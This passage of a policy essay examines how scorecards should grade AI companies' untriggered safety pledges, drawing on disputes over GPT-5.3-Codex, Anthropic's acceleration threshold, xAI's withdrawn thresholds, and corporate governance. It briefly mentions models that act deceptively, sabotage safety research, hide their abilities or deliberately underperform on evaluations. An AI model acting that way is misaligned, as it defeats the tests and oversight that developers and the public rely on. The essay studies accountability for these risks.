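OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule High out. An outside security lab, Irregular, had more mixed results. The model beat GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks but not at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage scenarios. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post, without mentioning the uncertainty. A grader who relied on that post would have put the pledge under "reached and acknowledged", but the system card supports only "applied as a precaution".

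### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The same release led to a dispute over different safeguards. OpenAI's framework required protections against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that these protections became mandatory once a model was rated High for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

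OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

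OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about what the trigger was. If a High cyber rating was enough, OpenAI had met it, at least by its own precautionary classification. If the trigger also required autonomy, someone had to establish whether the model was autonomous enough. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

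OpenAI's own evidence on autonomy is awkward for the company. The cybersecurity section of its system card described the model's attacks on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". This improvement doesn't prove that the model crossed any particular threshold. But OpenAI had added cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, and then omitted the misalignment safeguards although it could not measure autonomy with confidence. It could defend the difference by pointing out that the model had passed every cyber test while its autonomy proxies had come out negative, but the strength of that defence depends on how good the proxies are.

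A grader can't settle this case by running another test, because the main disagreement is about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a grader could reasonably do the same. The Midas Project made a similar point when it argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. But I would not record a broken pledge based only on one group's complaint.

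 "Disputed" is the fairer entry, with a note that OpenAI's reading became public only with the release itself.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In 2026, Anthropic's pledge about AI speeding up AI research went from "not reached" to "disputed" to "acknowledged" within about three months. The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

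METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, the date of the models under review. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. It described the trigger as an early warning threshold, so a company can cross it while its models are still fairly safe.

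On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), concluding from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She relied on METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and on its judgement that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

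Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

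(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

She thought the true figure might now be about ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. These figures are rough, but they show why a grader must check what a trigger measures. A company could report that AI had tripled its researchers' output and still be well short of a threshold for doubled progress.

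Anthropic's securities filings also changed quickly. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a grader who checked only those pages would have marked the pledge as untriggered.

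Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the announcement. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

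A grader should still accept the announcement, because a company seldom gains by declaring that it has met a danger threshold, although investors reading a share prospectus may welcome news of faster progress. The grader should record the pledge as "reached and acknowledged" from 10 November, with a note that the company relied on an expectation when it declared the threshold met. The grader can then assess the company's response separately. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap once it reached this threshold.

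### When the threshold moves

xAI's draft framework contained thresholds for cyber ability. Its model Grok 4 scored above them, but xAI had dropped them from the final version of the framework. Under the final text, Grok 4's cyber results triggered nothing.

xAI could say in its defence that a draft isn't a promise, and that companies publish drafts so that they can change them. A threshold may also turn out to be a bad one, if models pass it long before they can do serious harm. But if a company can remove any threshold that its models exceed, none of its pledges will ever be triggered. The order of events matters here. A company that drops a threshold before it has test results has less to explain than one that drops it afterwards.

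A company's explanation for changing a pledge also matters. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate correction from a weakened commitment. When Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026, it announced the change, explained that readers had found the wording unclear, and said that the substance was much the same. The July revision could have postponed the trigger by making faster research alone insufficient, but Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later.

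The fairest entry for Grok 4 is that it exceeded a draft threshold that xAI later withdrew. Calling this a broken pledge would overstate what a draft commits a company to, but an entry of "untriggered" would hide that the model had exceeded the only numerical thresholds xAI had proposed for this danger.

### Why missing triggers are not random

A company influences at every stage whether a trigger appears, so a grader can't treat missing triggers as chance and judge the company only by the pledges that were triggered. A long period without a trigger may mean that the models are safe, that the threshold is very high, or that the tests are too weak to find the ability that would trigger the pledge.

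A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the tests matters. Suppose that before any testing there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A strong test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models comes back negative. The chance that the model is over the threshold anyway is then

0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 4 percent.

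With a weak test that catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, the same negative result leaves a chance of

0.30 × 0.70 ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) ≈ 23 percent.

Without a test, it stays at 30 percent. A scorecard that records "not reached" in all three cases hides large differences in risk.

This also gives companies a reason to test less. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but only one tests thoroughly enough to discover the danger. That company must add safeguards or pause, and graders will examine how well it does so. The other company's pledge remains untriggered, so its record looks cleaner. A rule for scoring untriggered pledges will reward the company that tested less if it ignores how thoroughly each company tested.

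Companies sometimes act against this incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they were sure they had to, and Anthropic later announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. They may want to be known for caution, or fear being caught out later. So a grader shouldn't assume that every company that reports no trigger is evading its pledge, but should ask each one for evidence that it would have noticed if the trigger had been met.

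An early objection to conditional pledges was that they cover only the risks a company notices. Tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic fairly directly confirmed the objection when it admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, even though it had been looking for one. The problem may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

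Requiring a company to show that its models are safely below a threshold partly answers this objection, because uncertainty then counts as a reason to act. But it works only for dangers that are already listed. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a model develops a dangerous ability that no framework mentions, it may not trigger any pledge, and every company can truthfully report that it has kept its pledges.

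### A procedure for graders

A grader can work through these steps for each pledge:

1. Copy out the trigger from the framework in force on the grading date. Then find the earlier versions, including drafts, and note any change to the threshold and the reason given.
2. Identify the most capable model that the pledge covers, including models used only inside the company if the wording extends to them.
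3. Search system cards, risk reports and securities filings for a statement that the company has met the trigger or expects to. If there is one, record "reached and acknowledged" and grade the response.
4. If the company has added the promised safeguards without deciding whether it had to, record "applied as a precaution" and grade the safeguards.
5. Look for outsiders who argue that the model has met the trigger. If their evidence or their reading of the text is credible, record "disputed" and state whether the disagreement is about facts or wording.
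6. Compare the model's results with any threshold that the company has raised or removed. If the model exceeds the old one, record "threshold moved".
7. If none of these applies, look for test results. Record "not tested" or "result not published" where they are missing.
8. Where results exist, check that the testers tried hard to draw out the ability, allowed for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and preferably let an outsider see the evidence. Only then record "tested and not reached", with the date and the name of the model, and repeat the check when the company has a more capable one.

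## Full credit, no credit or partial credit

A grader who has established that Company A's pause pledge is untriggered must still decide how to handle the ten points set aside for it. Suppose A and B, which behave alike today, have each earned 45 of the other 90 points. Under face-value credit, A gets all ten points for a well-written pledge and finishes on 55, while B, which has promised nothing, stays on 45. Under zero credit, both finish on 45. The grader could also exclude the pledge and spread its weight across the other items, or give A part of the ten points for whatever an outsider can check today.

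### Face-value credit

The first argument for full credit is that when a company writes down its response before the danger arrives, its staff, regulators and the public can find faults in the plan while there is still time to fix them. Stelling and colleagues list this scrutiny as one function of a framework.

A vague pledge contains little that can be scrutinized. A grader who takes pledges at face value can reply that vague ones should score lower, as they do under SaferAI's criteria. But the deduction can be crude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored 50 percent on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when their safeguards fell short. OpenAI promised to halt, though its promise didn't cover models already in use, while xAI said only that it "may". The middle of SaferAI's scale moves in steps of 25 points, so quite different failings can get the same score.

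The next premise is that a published plan gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. AI Lab Watch argues that a company should generally announce its good actions as well as take them, because announcing an action makes the company more likely to carry it out and encourages other companies to copy it. But the company also controls the standard. In a 2025 comment in *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, Stein-Perlman called the safety standards in OpenAI's framework so vague that the company could presumably always say it met them. Another commenter added that OpenAI could change the framework again whenever it liked. That is true, but outsiders can at least see when a company weakens a written standard.

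The last premise is that a company deserves a reward for publishing its commitments. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, which Stelling and colleagues accept as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. A company that says nothing avoids that risk, so a scorecard that ignores pledges leaves A worse off than B for having made one. This is a good reason to give A some credit, but it doesn't show that A should get the same ten points as a company that has paused.

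### Why full credit rewards remote triggers

A company pays for a pause pledge only if a model meets the trigger. Suppose that a pause would cost $1 billion. One company sets its threshold at a level that it has a 30 percent chance of reaching within a few years, and another at a level that it has a 1 percent chance of reaching. The expected costs of the two pledges are

0.30 × $1 billion = $300 million and 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

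If both pledges are equally clear, face-value credit gives each company ten points, even though the second company's pledge costs it one-thirtieth as much. A company that wanted a high score and no interruption to its work would therefore raise its threshold and word its pledge clearly. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their method wouldn't detect this.

A trigger can also be remote because a company's models are weak. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies behind the frontier can publish ambitious documents more easily because they face less pressure to implement them. They leave the question to later research.

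G42 looks like a good example of the less flattering explanation. It came third overall with 24 percent, behind Anthropic on 34 and OpenAI on 33. It scored 90 percent, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing how secure its models should be at each level of danger. Its standard includes making it highly unlikely that even state-sponsored attackers could obtain a model's weights, but G42 will have to build that security only if it trains a model dangerous enough to require it.

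But remote pledges explain less of G42's rank than one might expect. SaferAI's overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts, on which G42 scored 17, 18, 24 and 38 percent. The 38 is for governance, where G42 earned marks for a risk committee and for promising annual external audits, and it owes both of those now, whatever its models can do. With the median governance score of 20 percent, its total would have been

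(17 + 18 + 24 + 20) ÷ 4 = 19.75 percent,

which is about level with Google DeepMind. SaferAI's part in drafting G42's framework may also have helped, since a company that drafts with the graders' assistance is likely to cover what they look for.

A grader can try to mark down policies whose thresholds are too high, but that takes close reading. In February 2025, just after several companies published frameworks for the Paris summit, Stein-Perlman called the new policies vague and weak, and complained that companies could leave their thresholds vague or set them extremely high. A commenter, Dan H, objected that xAI's thresholds were concrete and not extremely high. Stein-Perlman looked again, apologised for his sloppiness and agreed that xAI's draft thresholds for misuse seemed reasonably low.

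He also noticed that xAI treated a threshold as the level to which it would reduce a model's performance on dangerous tasks, while other companies treated it as the point at which they would add safeguards. His main worry was now whether xAI's safeguards would be robust. xAI later dropped its numerical cyber thresholds from the final framework, so a grader who had given the draft full credit would have had to take some of it back.

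### Zero credit

A grader who gives no points for untested pledges relies on three premises:

1. A scorecard should reward only what its grader can verify.
2. Nobody can verify that a company will keep a promise whose condition has not yet arisen.
3. A company can break or rewrite a voluntary promise at little cost.

There is good evidence for the third. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in his discussion thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, that Anthropic had weakened its level 3 security requirement days before it announced its level 3 protections in May 2025. One participant took this as confirming the cynical view that companies will revise a policy whenever it is about to require something they don't want to do. Another replied that Anthropic's employees do not regard the policy as public relations. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the pledge reliable,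 because the employees who believe in it may not be the people who decide whether to keep it.

The second premise is true of the company's future conduct, but a grader can still check what the pledge says, how high its threshold is and whether the company has built what it would need to carry out the response. A supporter of zero credit can accept this and reply that preparations are present conduct and should earn points under their own headings. That works if the scorecard has such headings. If it doesn't, a company that has spent two years preparing for a dangerous model gets the same score as one that has never thought about it.

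If points go only to safeguards already in use, a company must run safeguards now to raise its score, even on models that don't need them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) judged that even the best models of the time probably could not significantly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons. Checking the identity of every user of such a model would have annoyed customers and prevented almost no harm.

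A fair reply is that early safeguards are good practice, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it released Claude Opus 4. I find this convincing for cheap protections such as filters. The reply is much weaker for security that could resist a well-funded government, because such security is expensive and slows down everyone who works with the model.

Zero credit can also discourage companies from promising anything, particularly if the grader deducts points for broken promises. A company then gains nothing from a pledge until a model meets the trigger, and may lose points if it fails to act, so its safest course is to pledge nothing. In a forum discussion about keeping a public "wall of shame" for companies that backtrack, one participant warned that such a list would discourage promises specific enough to break. They also thought that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks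 some tends to be better than one that never makes any. A scorecard that combines zero credit with deductions could rank the company that made no commitments higher.

### Exclusion

Exclusion appears to be the most modest rule. A grader with no evidence about an item leaves it out of the score, just as a teacher might omit an exam missed for good reason from a pupil's average. A's 45 points out of 90 then scale to 50 out of 100.

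The rescaling implicitly assumes that a company would earn the same share of the pledge's points as it earned of all the others. A has earned half of the other points, so leaving out the pledge has the same effect as giving A five of the ten points for it. A company that had earned 80 percent elsewhere would in effect get eight, and one that had earned 20 percent would get two, whatever their pledges said. That might be a reasonable guess if companies that behave well in general also keep their promises under pressure. But it is a forecast, and a grader who makes one should say so and defend it.

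The grader must also decide how to treat B, which has no pledge to exclude. If the grader drops the item for both companies, they both finish on 50, and A gets nothing for planning. If the grader drops it only for companies with untriggered pledges, B scores zero on the item and stays on 45. A then gains five points for having any pledge, however vague the pledge or remote its trigger. In either case, improving its plan would not raise A's score.

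Exclusion can even penalise a company for admitting that a model has met a trigger, and a company with a better record elsewhere stands to lose more. A company that has earned 72 of the other 90 points scores 80 percent while the pledge is excluded. If one of its models then meets the trigger and the company does half of what it promised, it earns five of the pledge's ten points. Its score falls to 77 out of 100, or 77 percent. A company with 18 of the other 90 points would rise from 20 to 23 percent for the same half-kept promise.

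Excluding an item from the score makes sense when it doesn't apply to a company at all. For example, a pledge to pause training is irrelevant to a business that only sells access to other developers' models. The pledge is still relevant to a company that trains its own models, even if nothing has triggered it yet.

### The argument at the launch of AI Lab Watch

*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a scorecard on 30 April and asked for better criteria, and commenters argued over partial credit. Dan H of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had many objections, including that the site gave many points for voluntary commitments. He argued that companies could easily break these commitments, so nobody should trust them, and he found the number of "lipservice points" odd.

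Another commenter had the opposite concern about the criteria, which covered whether companies had particular protections in place. This commenter thought some of those protections were not worth the burden for the low-risk models of the day. They wanted the criteria for releasing models to start with whether the company had a plan to use the protections once its models were powerful, and whether it was implementing that plan credibly.

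Stein-Perlman agreed that the commenter had found a flaw. His example was "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies who is using its model. He suggested that a company should earn the points if it already ran the checks. It should also earn them if it had said or demonstrated that it was prepared to run them, as long as its danger threshold for starting was not too high. He had not put much effort into this in the published criteria because he didn't think it would change any company's score at the time.

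In the next reply, the commenter called the alternative to running the checks "thorny", because a company could then get points just by saying that it would do something. The commenter wrote that such statements should certainly not count for security, where a company should have to show that its model weights were actually secure. The commenter couldn't think of a fully convincing way to demonstrate only the capacity for security, but thought that a server that withstood attacks by well-resourced testers would be reasonably compelling evidence for part of it.

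The disagreement depends on whether a company must only say that it is prepared or must demonstrate it. If saying so is enough, Stein-Perlman's rule takes the pledge at face value, apart from checking the threshold. If the company has to demonstrate its preparation, the grader gives credit for actual preparation, and Dan H's complaint about lip service mostly no longer applies. SaferAI already uses a similar either-or rule in places. For example, it can give a company full marks for rigorous testing by outsiders even if the company does not test rigorously itself.

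Dan H did think at least one promise deserved credit. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future AI. Dan H called this a huge commitment that the scorecard did not reflect. Stein-Perlman replied that it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, for use over four years. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, it would be 3⁴ = 81 times as large after four years, and a fifth of the original amount would be 0.2 ÷ 81, or about 0.25 percent of the new total.

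Dan H answered that he had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much computing power while they themselves had too little, and that members of the team had described their computing power as a real asset. He was defending the promise by pointing to what the company was already doing, which is more or less the argument for partial credit. His answer also shows the rule's main weakness, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have checked what he had heard.

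### What partial credit should pay for

A grader who gives partial credit can divide the ten points between the plan and the preparations. Suppose three points are for a clear plan with a threshold that is not too high, three are for protections against misuse that the company has shown to work, and four are for security already in place. Suppose also that Company C has copied A's pledge but set a very remote threshold, while Company D has made A's pledge and tested its customer checks and filters in front of outsiders, but has not shown that its weights are secure. All four companies have earned 45 of the other 90 points.

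| Company | Face value | Zero credit | Exclusion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear pledge, reasonable threshold, nothing demonstrated | 55 | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| B: no pledge | 45 | 45 | 45 or 50 | 45 |
| C: A's wording, very remote threshold | 55 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| D: A's pledge, with tested protections against misuse | 55 | 45 | 50 | 51 |

Only partial credit gives A, C and D different scores. It gives A a small reward for its plan and a reason to do what D has done, and it gives C nothing for raising its threshold. The 3–3–4 split is a judgement, and another grader could defend a different one.

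Security needs stricter treatment because a company can't safely add it late. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* distinguishes a model's front door, where it should refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, from back doors that let somebody steal its weights. A company that has built and tested customer checks can switch them on when a model becomes dangerous. If it does so a week late, customers may misuse the model that week, but the checks still help afterwards. If thieves take the weights during that week, the company can't get them back by improving security later. Security also takes years to build, as Dan H pointed out in his criticism of the scorecard.

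A serious objection to partial credit is that it rewards what outsiders can see, which may not be what protects the model. Dan H thought that Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience of protecting valuable systems. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information. A strict rule would deny Google points for security that it probably had. To avoid partly measuring how much a company publishes, the grader could accept an independent auditor's statement in place of published details, or give a range of scores where the evidence is private.

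If a scorecard already has an item for protections against misuse, D's tested filters could earn points twice, once there and once under the pledge. The grader should decide in advance which item each preparation counts toward.

A company might also stage a demonstration for the graders and then let the protections decay. That is a reason to repeat the tests, but even a staged demonstration is better evidence than a sentence in a policy. The harder problem is that a company may be fully able to pause and still decide not to. Partial credit measures preparation, which makes it possible for the company to keep its promise but doesn't guarantee that it will.

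Stein-Perlman later moved AI Lab Watch in this direction. Under its criteria as of 2025, companies should "prepare" to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models could enable it, and to protect their weights from top-priority operations by the most capable cyber-attackers by the time AI massively speeds up research. This rule is hardly lenient. Of the seven companies he scored, the best got 14 percent for preparing against misuse and 5 percent for preparing their security, and five got zero for security. Companies had published plenty of pledges by then, but he could find little preparation behind them.

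### Two scores instead of one

A grader can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving one score for the plan and another for conduct. AI Lab Watch partly did this by listing companies' commitments on a separate page that did not affect the scorecard.

A combined score can hide the difference between a company's written plan and its practice. SaferAI, which grades only the text of frameworks, gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. They regard the assessments as complementary. Together, the scores show that Meta's plan was about as good as Google DeepMind's and its practice apparently much worse. An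 average would put Meta on 13 percent and Google DeepMind on 20, without showing that the gap came from practice.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and the documents released with each model. It dropped that approach partly because large companies publish more and because a paper may describe something the company no longer does. For example, Anthropic described open-ended attack testing in a 2022 paper, but the graders couldn't tell whether the company still did it regularly. Rating only the frameworks made the comparison fairer but excluded most of the evidence about conduct.

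Journalists and companies may quote whichever of the two scores is more convenient. C could advertise its excellent plan and leave out its empty record. The grader can make this harder by always printing the scores side by side and not giving high marks to plans with remote thresholds.

Two scores also leave open what to enter in the conduct column for an untriggered pledge. A zero would bring back zero credit, and a blank that the grader leaves out of the average would bring back exclusion. The entry should be words, such as "not yet tested", with the date and the most capable model that the company has checked. A participant in the "wall of shame" discussion suggested something similar, a table with one colour for companies that never promised an action, another for those that promised it, and a third for those that do it. Such a table would show a promise as an improvement on silence without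 treating it as an achievement. Another participant objected that nearly all the commitments are too weak or vague to matter and that promises about the future are easy to make. For that reason, a table of promises also needs a column for their quality.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Some readers want a prediction. For example, an engineer choosing between job offers may want to know which company would stop if its model became dangerous. Unless a company is certain to keep or break its word, face-value credit is too high and zero credit is too low. These readers need discounted credit, which reduces the score for the text by the chance that the company would not carry it out. They also need the grader to penalise remote thresholds, since C could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model.

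Other scorecards aim to improve companies' policies, so their scoring should depend on what a company would do to gain the next point. When hardly any company had a framework, full credit for publishing one could encourage others to follow. Now that a dozen or more have one, the same points reward companies for what they have already done. Partial credit gives them a reason to lower a threshold or test a safeguard. But changing the rule makes scores hard to compare between years, and Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed to track progress. A grader who switches can publish one edition with scores under both rules.

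A regulator that can force a company to keep its pledge mostly needs to know whether the pledge would be enough if kept. It can judge that from the text, and an estimate of the company's sincerity adds little. It would benefit most from a separate score for the plan, with reasons for each clause and a note on whether any model has met the trigger. A regulator that can't enforce the pledge also needs the engineer's prediction. Investors could lose money in a pause, so they need to estimate the chance of one by multiplying the chance that a model meets the trigger by the chance that the company would then stop.

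A public scorecard serves all of these readers, so it should publish the separate scores and explain how it combines them. Soon after AI Lab Watch appeared, a reader asked for a way to change the weights, and Stein-Perlman put the scores into a spreadsheet for people to copy. With a spreadsheet like that, a reader who thinks untested pledges are worthless can set those ten points to zero and see whether the ranking changes.

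## Governance, law and readiness as signs that a pledge would be kept

An engineer who wants to know whether Company A would really stop can look for a sacrifice A has made that a bluffing company would have found too great. A's assurances are weak evidence, because a company that planned to break its pledge would give the same ones.

Political scientists call this a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to send one when it wants a rival to believe a threat. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they back down, usually by committing themselves in front of a domestic audience that would punish a retreat. Or they can sink costs by paying now, for instance to mobilise troops, whether or not the rival ever tests the threat.

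*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applied both ideas to AI. A company ties its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sinks costs by building expensive test facilities. CSET also described installment costs, which a company keeps paying, such as those of lasting arrangements for verifying its systems. It pays reducible costs up front but may partly earn them back, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

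### Why a bluffing company would not pay

Suppose a good reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a company, and the security it has promised costs $200 million. A company that means to keep its pledge expects to need the security eventually, so building it now saves, say, $180 million later, and the company gains 50 + 180 − 200 = $30 million. A company that means to break its pledge will never need the security, so it would lose 200 − 50 = $150 million by building it. An outsider who sees the finished security can therefore infer that the company probably means to keep its pledge.

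The inference fails if the reward is too large. If the reputation were worth $300 million, the bluffing company would also build the security and come out $100 million ahead. Its AI model would be safer, but outsiders would learn nothing about whether the company meant to keep its pledge. A company about to sell shares to the public could be in this position.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he admitted that leaders sometimes do bluff in real crises and called this a puzzle. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. AI companies have a similar reason to prefer promises to spending. A sincere promise requires little of a company until a model meets the trigger, but it may then bind the company to a pause that does no good. Anthropic gave roughly that risk as its reason for loosening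 its own pledge.

Some experimental evidence suggests that costly signals persuade people. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. But a persuasive signal can be inaccurate, and Quek studied international relations rather than AI companies.

A grader also has to judge how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it stands for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this fakeability, and lists perverse incentives among the things that can change a signal's meaning over time. Scorecards can create such incentives, because a company can set up a safety committee just to earn the points a grader gives for having one.

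### Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them

To keep a pause pledge, someone inside the company has to turn down revenue. The pledge is more believable if that person has the authority to stop a release and wouldn't profit from it. The three companies with the highest overall grades in the AI Safety Index have arranged this quite differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
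| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not clear from its framework |
| Who can overrule them | The board, after an independent trust elects most of its members | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | Not clear from its framework |
| Who hears of trouble | The board must; the public may | The board committee, which can demand reports | Governments, if the company follows through on an aim to tell them |
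| SaferAI governance score, 2025 texts | 49% | 35% | 11% |
| AI Safety Index governance grade, July 2026 | B | C | C− |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and only then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the two approvers. The officer has substantial duties, including approving decisions about models, reviewing major contracts and ensuring that safety work gets enough resources. But the officer also interprets the policy, and so helps decide what a pledge means and whether the company has kept it.

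The Trust's greatest power, which comes from the company's share structure, is that its trustees can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. If they thought Anthropic was about to break a pause pledge, they could replace those directors, and the new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. It is unclear whether they could do this before a model's release.

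The founders will also hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and planned safeguards, then makes recommendations that the company's leaders can bypass. Stelling and colleagues scored the group 90 percent as an advisory committee but only 50 percent as a check on management. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending the leaders' power to override it. OpenAI's board can also reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. These powers help only if the directors learn of the decision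 in time and are willing to act.

Directors may also need the staff's support. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nobody doubted its formal power to do so, but he was back within a week after most of the employees threatened to leave. A grader who credits a board or a trust with the power to stop a release should ask who would resist and what they could do.

Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without saying whether they advise or oversee. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10 percent on that criterion, and only two of the twelve companies scored lower on governance overall. Google may well have capable reviewers it doesn't name, but outsiders can't tell when a company has bypassed a body they can't identify, so the arrangement does little to constrain it. The Future of Life Institute asks the company to specify who decides,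 appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

These weaknesses are common. The median governance score among SaferAI's twelve companies was 20 percent, while a company that adopted the best provisions in the group would have scored 75. This gap was the widest in the assessment's four parts, perhaps because companies could copy these practices from older industries but mostly have not. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 percent, and only Anthropic scored above 25. Appointing such an officer is easy, so it shows little about a company's intentions, though failing to appoint one shows more.

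### Who would find out

A company faces no penalty for breaking its pledge if nobody outside the executive suite finds out. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. It updates the board on these reports every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. Each year it commissions an outside review, which focuses on whether it followed its main procedures rather than on whether the outcomes were safe.

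At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. With that many potential witnesses, a breach would be hard to hide. Until July 2026, the policy gave these reports to all staff with regular clearance, which meant more potential witnesses. Anthropic said it narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

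Stelling and colleagues scored companies on encouraging staff to speak up, giving Anthropic 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75, and OpenAI 25. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less. A written policy can still mislead a grader. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

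None of these scores shows that a governance structure has stopped a release that executives wanted. Stelling and colleagues argue by analogy with other high-risk industries, where independent oversight helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The analogy is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a case in which an AI company's officer or board blocked a release over executives' objections.

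### What California's law adds

A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

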